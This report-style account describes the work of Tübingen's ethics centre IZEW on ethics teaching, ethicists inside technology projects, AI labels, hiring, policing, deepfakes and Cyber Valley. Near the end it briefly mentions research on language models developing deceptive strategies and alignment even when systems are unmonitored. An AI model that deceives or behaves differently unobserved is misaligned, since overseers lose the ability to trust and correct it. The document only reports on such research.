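Uta Müller's group studies how people learn to make ethical judgements, from primary school to adult education. Its work is related to the compulsory ethics course for trainee teachers that began in 2001, but now extends well beyond that course. According to IZEW, the group is also interested in the ethical significance of how organisations are built.

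In 2026 Simon Meisch and Müller edited *Streiten – aber richtig!* ("Argue, but properly!"), a volume on controversies in school. It starts from the premise that disagreement is unavoidable and necessary in a liberal society and arises naturally at school. The contributors look for educational and ethical principles to guide teachers in handling it. Pupils get no practice in arguing if their teacher avoids every quarrel, but treating every question as open may make a plain falsehood look like one opinion among others.

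The centre's way of analysing moral arguments is useful here. Suppose a class argues over whether the school canteen should stop serving meat. One pupil says that meat production harms the climate, and another says that nobody may tell him what to eat. The pupils can check the first claim against the evidence, but the second is a moral claim that emissions figures cannot refute. The teacher can ask the first pupil what follows from the harm, and the second whether his freedom has limits when others bear the consequences. The pupils may still disagree, but they will know what they disagree about, and nobody has to adopt the teacher's opinion.

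This works less well when a pupil does not accept the others as equals, because a teacher can hardly stay neutral about whether some of the pupils belong in the class. In May 2025 Meisch and Müller held a meeting with the state's agency for civic education on how schools and universities can respond to anti-democratic attitudes and far-right convictions among young people.

Meisch leads several projects on teaching methods. In one, on "flipped learning", students work through the material beforehand and use the lesson for ethical discussion. In another, he examined whether the centre could offer an open online course in applied ethics. He also organised the two 2025 workshops on ethical advice for public authorities with the University of Zurich and Switzerland's federal ethics committee on non-human biotechnology. It is hard to tell how well this teaching works, because there is no set of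 correct answers for assessing ethical judgement.

### Ethicists inside technology projects

Spindler's Co-laborative Research and Innovation group practises and studies integrated ethics research, in which ethicists are project partners with their own share of the work. They learn enough about the technology to ask sensible moral questions, and they raise them while the engineers can still change the design. Spindler also coordinates the research ministry's network for such research.

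In 2025 the centre published *Bitte intervenieren Sie!* ("Please intervene!"), a discussion paper from that network by Spindler, her colleague Céline Gressel and seven others. They call for "collaborative interventions" to give ethical, legal and social questions a stronger place in technology projects. This suggests that even people who work with the method think these questions get too little weight.

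PRETINA, an eye-tracking project running from August 2024 to July 2027, is an example of what ethicists do in practice. Devices that record where people look can reveal a lot about them. In 2025, Gressel and Theresa Krampe took a virtual-reality game called *AbracaData* to the Gamescom trade fair in Cologne. The game made players aware of what happens to such data, while the researchers recorded their gaze and interviewed them. The partners include the Stuttgart company Blickshift. According to the University of Kassel's *Privacy-preserving and legally compliant eye tracking in everyday digital life (PRETINA)*, the project has 1.83 million euros in funding and should produce guidelines that let companies use the data profitably while protecting privacy effectively. The ethicists can influence how companies track eyes, but the project's aim is based on the assumption that companies will track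 them.

The main objection to this method is that the ethicists' presence may make a technology look more acceptable than their findings justify. Ethicists join a project after the ministry has approved its purpose and the partners have divided up the work. They can recommend changes but cannot stop the technology, and even if the engineers ignore them, the partners can tell the public that ethicists took part.

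The worry is greatest with surveillance, and MUSKAT is a good test case. From September 2014 to November 2017, its partners developed a system of cameras and other sensors to help the police find suspects in crowds. The federal research ministry funded the project, but according to IZEW's *MUSKAT*, the Fraunhofer institute IOSB commissioned the centre's part. IOSB also coordinated the project and developed the image analysis, so the ethicists were working for one of the system's developers.

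Fraunhofer IOSB's *Detection of criminals in crowds in complex operational situations (MUSKAT)* states that the work built on the results of MuViT, in which Ammicht Quinn's team had critically examined such cameras. It also describes a planned working demonstrator as the basis for "technical, legal and practical evaluations", but doesn't mention ethical ones. IZEW's *Research Focus Security Ethics* dates Krüger's ethical assessment of MUSKAT to 2018, after the project had ended. He may well have advised the engineers during the project, but an assessment published after it ended could no longer change the demonstrator.

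Researchers involved in such work have noticed that their own position is problematic. Möllers (2015), a former member of MuViT's Potsdam team, wrote her dissertation, *Forschen im Kontext von Videoüberwachung*, on university research caught between science, politics and the public.

Potthast and Brand offer one possible reply, calling ethics "not a roadblock but rather an enabler". They were writing about sustainability in universities, where most people involved share the goal. The phrase is less reassuring when applied to a system that finds suspects in crowds, because part of the dispute is whether such a system should be built at all.

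A better defence is that the engineers would probably go ahead without the ethicists. Ethicists who work on a project can object to a feature while it is still being designed, whereas outside critics usually see the product once it is finished, when changes are expensive and the choice is to accept or reject it. Working with developers also does not seem to have stopped the centre's staff from criticising security technology, since Krüger helped to write the harsh verdict on airport security while MUSKAT was running. But he was judging an industry programme, and it is harder to be so blunt about a partner's product.

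The defence therefore depends on whether the ethicists have their own grant, can publish whatever they find and may recommend early on that the partners stop. MuViT met the first condition, because its researchers had their own project, from which they accompanied the engineers, whereas in MUSKAT the ethicists worked for the developer.

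## How did digital and AI ethics grow within the centre?

The centre's security researchers came to study algorithms through their work on scanners and cameras, while their colleagues in media ethics started with public debate and did not yet study AI. In late 2012 the centre advertised for a leader of a junior research group funded by the Excellence Initiative, the forerunner of today's Excellence Strategy. According to the advertisement, IZEW's *Leitung der Nachwuchsforschungsgruppe „Medienethik in interdisziplinärer Perspektive“*, the group would start with its leader and one doctoral researcher and could run until October 2017. It would study how new forms of public communication affect values and norms, and whether these forms destroy social ties or create new ones.

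### From media ethics to AI

Jessica Heesen led the junior research group on media ethics, which began in 2013. In 2016 she was looking for another doctoral researcher, and IZEW's *Promotionsstelle im Rahmen der Nachwuchsforschungsgruppe Medienethik* suggested topics such as digitalisation in sub-Saharan Africa and the conflict between information as a commodity and as a common good. The group's funding ended in 2017. IZEW's *Research Focus Media Ethics and Information Technology* traces the centre's later work on data, privacy and AI back to this small group.

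In its first newsletter, IZEW (2019) reports that it "focused and expanded" its AI research in 2018. That year, the centre helped the university win a cluster of excellence on machine learning, a large research programme with federal and state funding. It also became involved in Plattform Lernende Systeme, the federal research ministry's expert network on AI. Around the same time, the state's science ministry gave more than 2.1 million euros over three years to digilog@bw, a consortium on society in the digital age that Heesen led with colleagues from Karlsruhe and Mannheim, according to the University of Tübingen's *land funds research into society in digital change*. The centre already had people who could do this work, but the sudden availability of funding probably explains the timing.

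By 2019 the centre had sorted its research into three fields, including "Society, Culture and Technological Transformation", which Ammicht Quinn headed. IZEW's *Research Focuses* divides this field into security ethics, media ethics and information technology, technology ethics, and social cohesion. In 2019 Ammicht Quinn also joined the steering committee of the machine learning cluster, and Heesen took over the federal platform's working group on security, privacy, law and ethics.

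In a public lecture in October 2019, Ammicht Quinn, who was not an AI enthusiast, called for a "culture of reflection" about AI. She wanted people to discuss the parts of human life that a machine can use because they are countable, together with the parts that are not.

The centre has since dissolved the field, and two of its six current groups have AI in their names. Heesen's group, Media Ethics, Philosophy of Technology and AI, studies digital technology as a medium and tool of society. Its topics, according to IZEW's *Research group*, include cloud infrastructure, children's rights, virtual worlds and the "digital afterlife", in which software imitates the dead. Wulf Loh's group, Robotics and AI, asks whether the result is fair when people and machines act together, who supervises whom, and when people trust a machine too much.

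The two groups overlap. Lou Brandner and Markus Spöhrer belong to both, and Heesen and Loh have led projects together. IZEW's *Research group* describes two separate tasks for Loh's group. It works with developers on particular devices, and it asks whether society should want such technology at all, including whether a "techno-fix" is the right answer to a social problem. The second task partly addresses the worry that ethicists inside a project lend it legitimacy, provided that the group also applies its general criticism to the projects it works on.

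Judging by their titles, 16 of the 31 projects in IZEW's 2025 list study a digital technology or what people do with it. This count excludes projects that only use software as a tool. Ten of the 16 deal with AI or robots, four with privacy, one with disinformation and one with surveillance images in video games.

Three cases are debatable: a database of Japanese visual media, a feasibility study for an online ethics course, and a water supply project whose closing event also covered AI. Including them raises the total to 19. For 2019, the same rule gives 11 of 34 entries after removing one duplicate, although IZEW's list for that year also includes a colloquium and a workshop series. The share has risen from about a third in 2019 to about half.

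### From principles to a label

In 2020, when companies, governments and professional bodies were publishing many sets of AI principles, Thilo Hagendorff compared 22 of them in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*. He worked for the machine learning cluster at the time, but the centre's 2019 review lists him as a member, and he also appears among the staff of Ammicht Quinn's field in IZEW's *Department of Society, Culture and Technological Change*. The centre can therefore fairly claim partial credit for the study.

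Hagendorff listed the issues each document raised and checked how often they recurred. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in roughly four fifths of the guidelines. He noticed that engineers can offer, or are already developing, technical solutions to these issues. The guidelines rarely covered political abuse of AI, such as automated propaganda, or its hidden harms, such as badly paid data labelling, mining and electronic waste. Care, help and social responsibility were also largely missing.

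He also complained that nothing happens to people who ignore a guideline. He cited an experiment in which researchers gave software developers and students a series of ethical decisions. Those who had been shown the code of ethics of the main American computing association decided no differently from those who had not. Hagendorff concluded that ethicists should engage more closely with technical detail and pay more attention to the character and situation of the people who build the systems.

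Some of the gaps Hagendorff found have since become topics at the centre. In a short 2025 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Leonie Bossert and Loh argue that the carbon footprint of large language models is not enough on its own to assess how sustainable they are. Hagendorff now leads a research group in Stuttgart, where he studies how language models behave and how they can develop deceptive strategies, according to the University of Stuttgart's *Dr. Thilo Hagendorff*.

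The AI Ethics Impact Group, brought together by the German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Foundation, tried to make ethical principles checkable. Hagendorff, Heesen and Loh helped write its report, *From Principles to Practice*. The centre's 2019 project list includes a project on anchoring ethics in the use of AI in a way that suits technical standards, which is very probably this work.

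The report breaks a value down into criteria, each criterion into indicators, and each indicator into observables, which an inspector can check for. For transparency in software that ranks job applicants, one criterion is that the maker discloses where the data came from. The indicator is whether anyone has documented the data's origin. The possible observables range from a complete log of all training and operating data, through records that only a data supplier keeps, to no records at all. The inspector notes which applies and gives the corresponding grade.

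Grades for many indicators add up to a grade for transparency, and the software gets separate grades for privacy, justice and other values. The authors proposed showing these grades on a label like the energy label on refrigerators. They tied the grade a buyer should require to how much harm the system could do and whether the people affected can avoid its decisions. A low grade may be acceptable for a music recommender but would not be for hiring software.

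The scheme makes it harder for a company to simply call its product transparent. But somebody still has to decide how much each indicator counts, and readers can't see this value judgement in the final letter grade. If an employer kept perfect records of data that are biased against women, the software would earn a good grade for transparency. Only the grade for justice could reveal the problem, and only if its indicators were well chosen. Ammicht Quinn's warning about what nobody can count applies here too.

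In 2022, VDE published the scheme as a specification, VDE SPEC 90012, which companies can choose to follow. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has created legal duties for risky systems, so a label now has to help companies meet the law or offer buyers something beyond what it requires.

### Hiring, policing and deepfakes

FAIR, a project on fair automated recruiting, also focused on job applicants. It ran from 2023 to 2025 with funding from the state's science ministry, and Heesen and Simon Hirsbrunner led the centre's part. *AI-driven active sourcing in recruitment* (Hadzić, Brandner and two colleagues, 2025), an article from this research, examines how people can contest an automated hiring system's decisions about them.

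Active sourcing makes the question particularly hard. Recruiters search for suitable people themselves, for example on professional networks, and software suggests whom to approach. Unlike a rejected applicant, someone the software never suggested does not know that there was a job or a decision. European data protection law lets people contest certain decisions that a machine makes alone, but this right is of little use to someone who never learns of the decision, and a recruiter who picks from the machine's list can say that a human decided.

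A complaints procedure at the end is therefore not enough. People would have to know that a system is searching their profiles, and someone would have to be able to check whom it leaves out. Brandner, Hirsbrunner and colleagues had already examined the data behind such systems in their 2023 paper on automated job interviews, *How Data Quality Determines AI Fairness*. If the fault lies in the data, a single candidate can hardly prove it, because it only shows up when someone compares many candidates. The centre's 2025 project list gives funders and leaders but no results, so it is unclear whether FAIR has changed any hiring software.

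VIKING is a project on trustworthy AI for the police, funded by the federal research ministry. Brandner leads the centre's part, on the conditions under which the police can put ethical requirements into practice. VIKING followed PEGASUS (2020 to 2023), a project on how the police analyse large, mixed collections of data in organised crime cases.

A common requirement for AI is that a human oversee it. In a chapter on AI in police work, Louban, Brandner and Schönrock (2025) treat this oversight as an institutional challenge as well as an ethical one. To see why, suppose software goes through thousands of seized messages and marks forty as suspicious. An officer is supposed to check them, but she may have only an hour, and people tend to accept a machine's suggestions, which psychologists call automation bias. If she dismisses a message that later turns out to matter, her superiors will ask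 why she overruled the system, whereas nobody is likely to blame her for following it.

Training the officer to be sceptical would help only a little. She also needs enough time, some idea of why the software marked a message, and superiors who accept that she will sometimes be wrong to overrule it. Checking the forty marked messages would not show her what the software missed in the others. A police force could meet a formal requirement for human oversight without anyone overseeing the software effectively. IZEW has since strengthened its work in this area, naming Anna Louban among its new colleagues in April 2026.

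Maria Pawelec, a political scientist who joined the centre in 2016, studies deepfakes, which are images, sound or video that AI has generated or altered so that people seem to say or do things they never did. Her *Deepfakes and Democracy (Theory)* (2022) examines which functions of a democracy are damaged by known and possible uses of deepfakes, whereas much of the debate was about voters believing a fake. Pawelec took these functions from a theory that judges a democracy by whether it includes the people whom a decision affects, lets them form a common will through debate, and reaches decisions they can accept.

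She found threats to all three. Fake pornography can humiliate women and drive them out of public life even if no viewer believes it is real, so detection software cannot prevent all of the harm. A politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as a fake. Debate suffers when people cannot agree on what happened, and decisions lose legitimacy as a result. She explained how these harms arise but did not measure how often they occur.

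In *Decent deepfakes?* (2024), Pawelec turned to professional developers of the technology. She examined their ethical considerations and how far these could help to govern deepfakes. She also worked with Luzia Sievi on PREVENT, a project that ended in 2025 and dealt with training against disinformation campaigns. They wrote guidance for security authorities on false information in social media and presented it in April 2025 to the project's partners and some of the authorities concerned. Such guidance has to take into account that people need the authorities to correct a false evacuation order quickly during a flood, but few would want the police to rule on which political claims are true.

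According to IZEW's *Maria Pawelec*, her current project, DEEP-PRISMA, is about protecting people's privacy and other rights against abuse by deepfakes. In December 2025 the centre advertised a doctoral post on deepfakes, privacy, sexual self-determination and democracy. The emphasis has shifted somewhat from how deepfakes deceive the public to how they harm the people depicted.

### What "aligning" AI means in Tübingen

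Heesen's group works closely with the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. In March 2025 the two universities held a conference on a transatlantic "roadmap" for regulating AI. In August, researchers from both universities published *AI Governance & Democracy*, a position paper with principles for regulation and goals for joint research. The paper is an academic statement and is not binding. It appeared when agreement between European and American governments on such rules was hard to imagine.

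A workshop called "Aligning AI with Society" followed on 25 and 26 September 2025. IZEW describes the workshop's subject as reconciling AI systems with the values, norms and needs of society. Participants came from computer science, ethics, and the social and cultural sciences.

In technical AI research, "alignment" usually has the narrower meaning of getting a system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend, even when it is unmonitored or in a situation its training did not cover. A system could meet this standard and still fail the Tübingen one. For example, if an employer wants staff who resemble the present staff, hiring software that accurately finds them is aligned with the employer's goal, but its social effect may be unjust. Better training methods would not fix this, because the software already does what the employer wants.

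The two kinds of research overlap where engineers have to choose what to train a system to do. They need a way to decide whose values count and what to do when people disagree, which philosophers and social scientists have long studied. A society that has agreed on its values still needs a technical way to make a system follow them reliably. The centre's projects contribute mainly to the first problem. Hagendorff's current work on deception in language models is closer to the second, but he does it in Stuttgart.

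In July 2026 the centre announced another contribution to the debate on AI and democracy, a policy brief to which Jacqueline Bellon of Loh's group contributed. The brief is mainly the work of CETE-P, a centre for environmental and technology ethics in Prague. The Czech Academy of Sciences lists three CETE-P researchers as leading the brief and Bellon as one of five cooperating authors. She worked on its ideas about AI literacy and the information environment.

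CETE-P's *Improving Existing EU Policy to Preserve Cognitive Agency* (2026) defines cognitive agency as meaningful control over the abilities with which people form, assess and revise their beliefs. On this view, the threat to cognitive agency is larger than any single false claim. The authors' Google Images search for "baby peacock" returned a mix of photographs and AI-generated pictures, which someone who has never seen a peacock chick cannot easily tell apart. People can lose a reliable source in this way even if nobody intended to deceive them.

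The paper therefore recommends that the European Union treat the decay of the information environment as a risk in its own right under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It also recommends that schools teach how generative AI works and how to weigh evidence, and that researchers get easier access to platform data, with deadlines and penalties for companies that stall. Researchers can already set up artificial user profiles and record what a platform shows them, but platforms block such accounts and the results soon go out of date.

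The boldest proposal is to widen the definition of manipulation to include "careless influence", in which someone pursues a goal through other people's beliefs without caring whether those people see good reasons. This would cover feeds that distort opinions because their operators only want attention, which existing rules miss. But it would also cover much ordinary advertising and election campaigning. A regulator would need a further test to tell them apart, and a government could misuse a vague test against its critics. The call for data access is less original but easier to put into law, and without such access nobody could show that a feed has the feared effects.

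### Cyber Valley

The centre's most contested connection is to Cyber Valley, an AI research alliance that began in the Stuttgart and Tübingen region in 2016. The alliance's members include the state of Baden-Württemberg, the Max Planck Society, the universities of Stuttgart and Tübingen, Amazon, Bosch and several car makers.

Local opponents organised against it, and in late 2018 students and other protesters occupied a university lecture hall. They objected that large companies would gain influence over publicly funded research, that the results could serve surveillance and the military, and that well-paid newcomers would push up rents in a town already short of housing. Amazon's plan for a research building in Tübingen drew particular anger, but in November 2019 the town council agreed to sell the company a plot of land.

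Supporters of the alliance answered that its scientists do basic research, publish what they find and do not work on weapons. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of secret contract research, but it does less to address the worry about later use, because armies can also read published papers.

The response also included an advisory board from outside the alliance's management. Its members elected Ammicht Quinn as spokesperson in November 2019, and she still chaired the board, now called the Public Advisory Board, in 2025. IZEW describes it as an independent body that examines planned research projects for their ethical and social implications, but mentions no power to forbid them. The board reviews only proposals for research within the alliance, not what member companies do in their own laboratories.

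The board at least sees projects before they start, whereas the centre's ethicists in technology projects usually do not. Ammicht Quinn also knows the field well because she sat on the steering committee of the machine learning cluster. But an opponent could object that this role makes her part of the research community she is supposed to examine, and that her own university belongs to the alliance.

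The board could answer some of this by publishing its objections and what the researchers did about them, but it could not satisfy the protesters' main demand, a say in whether Tübingen should have such an alliance at all.
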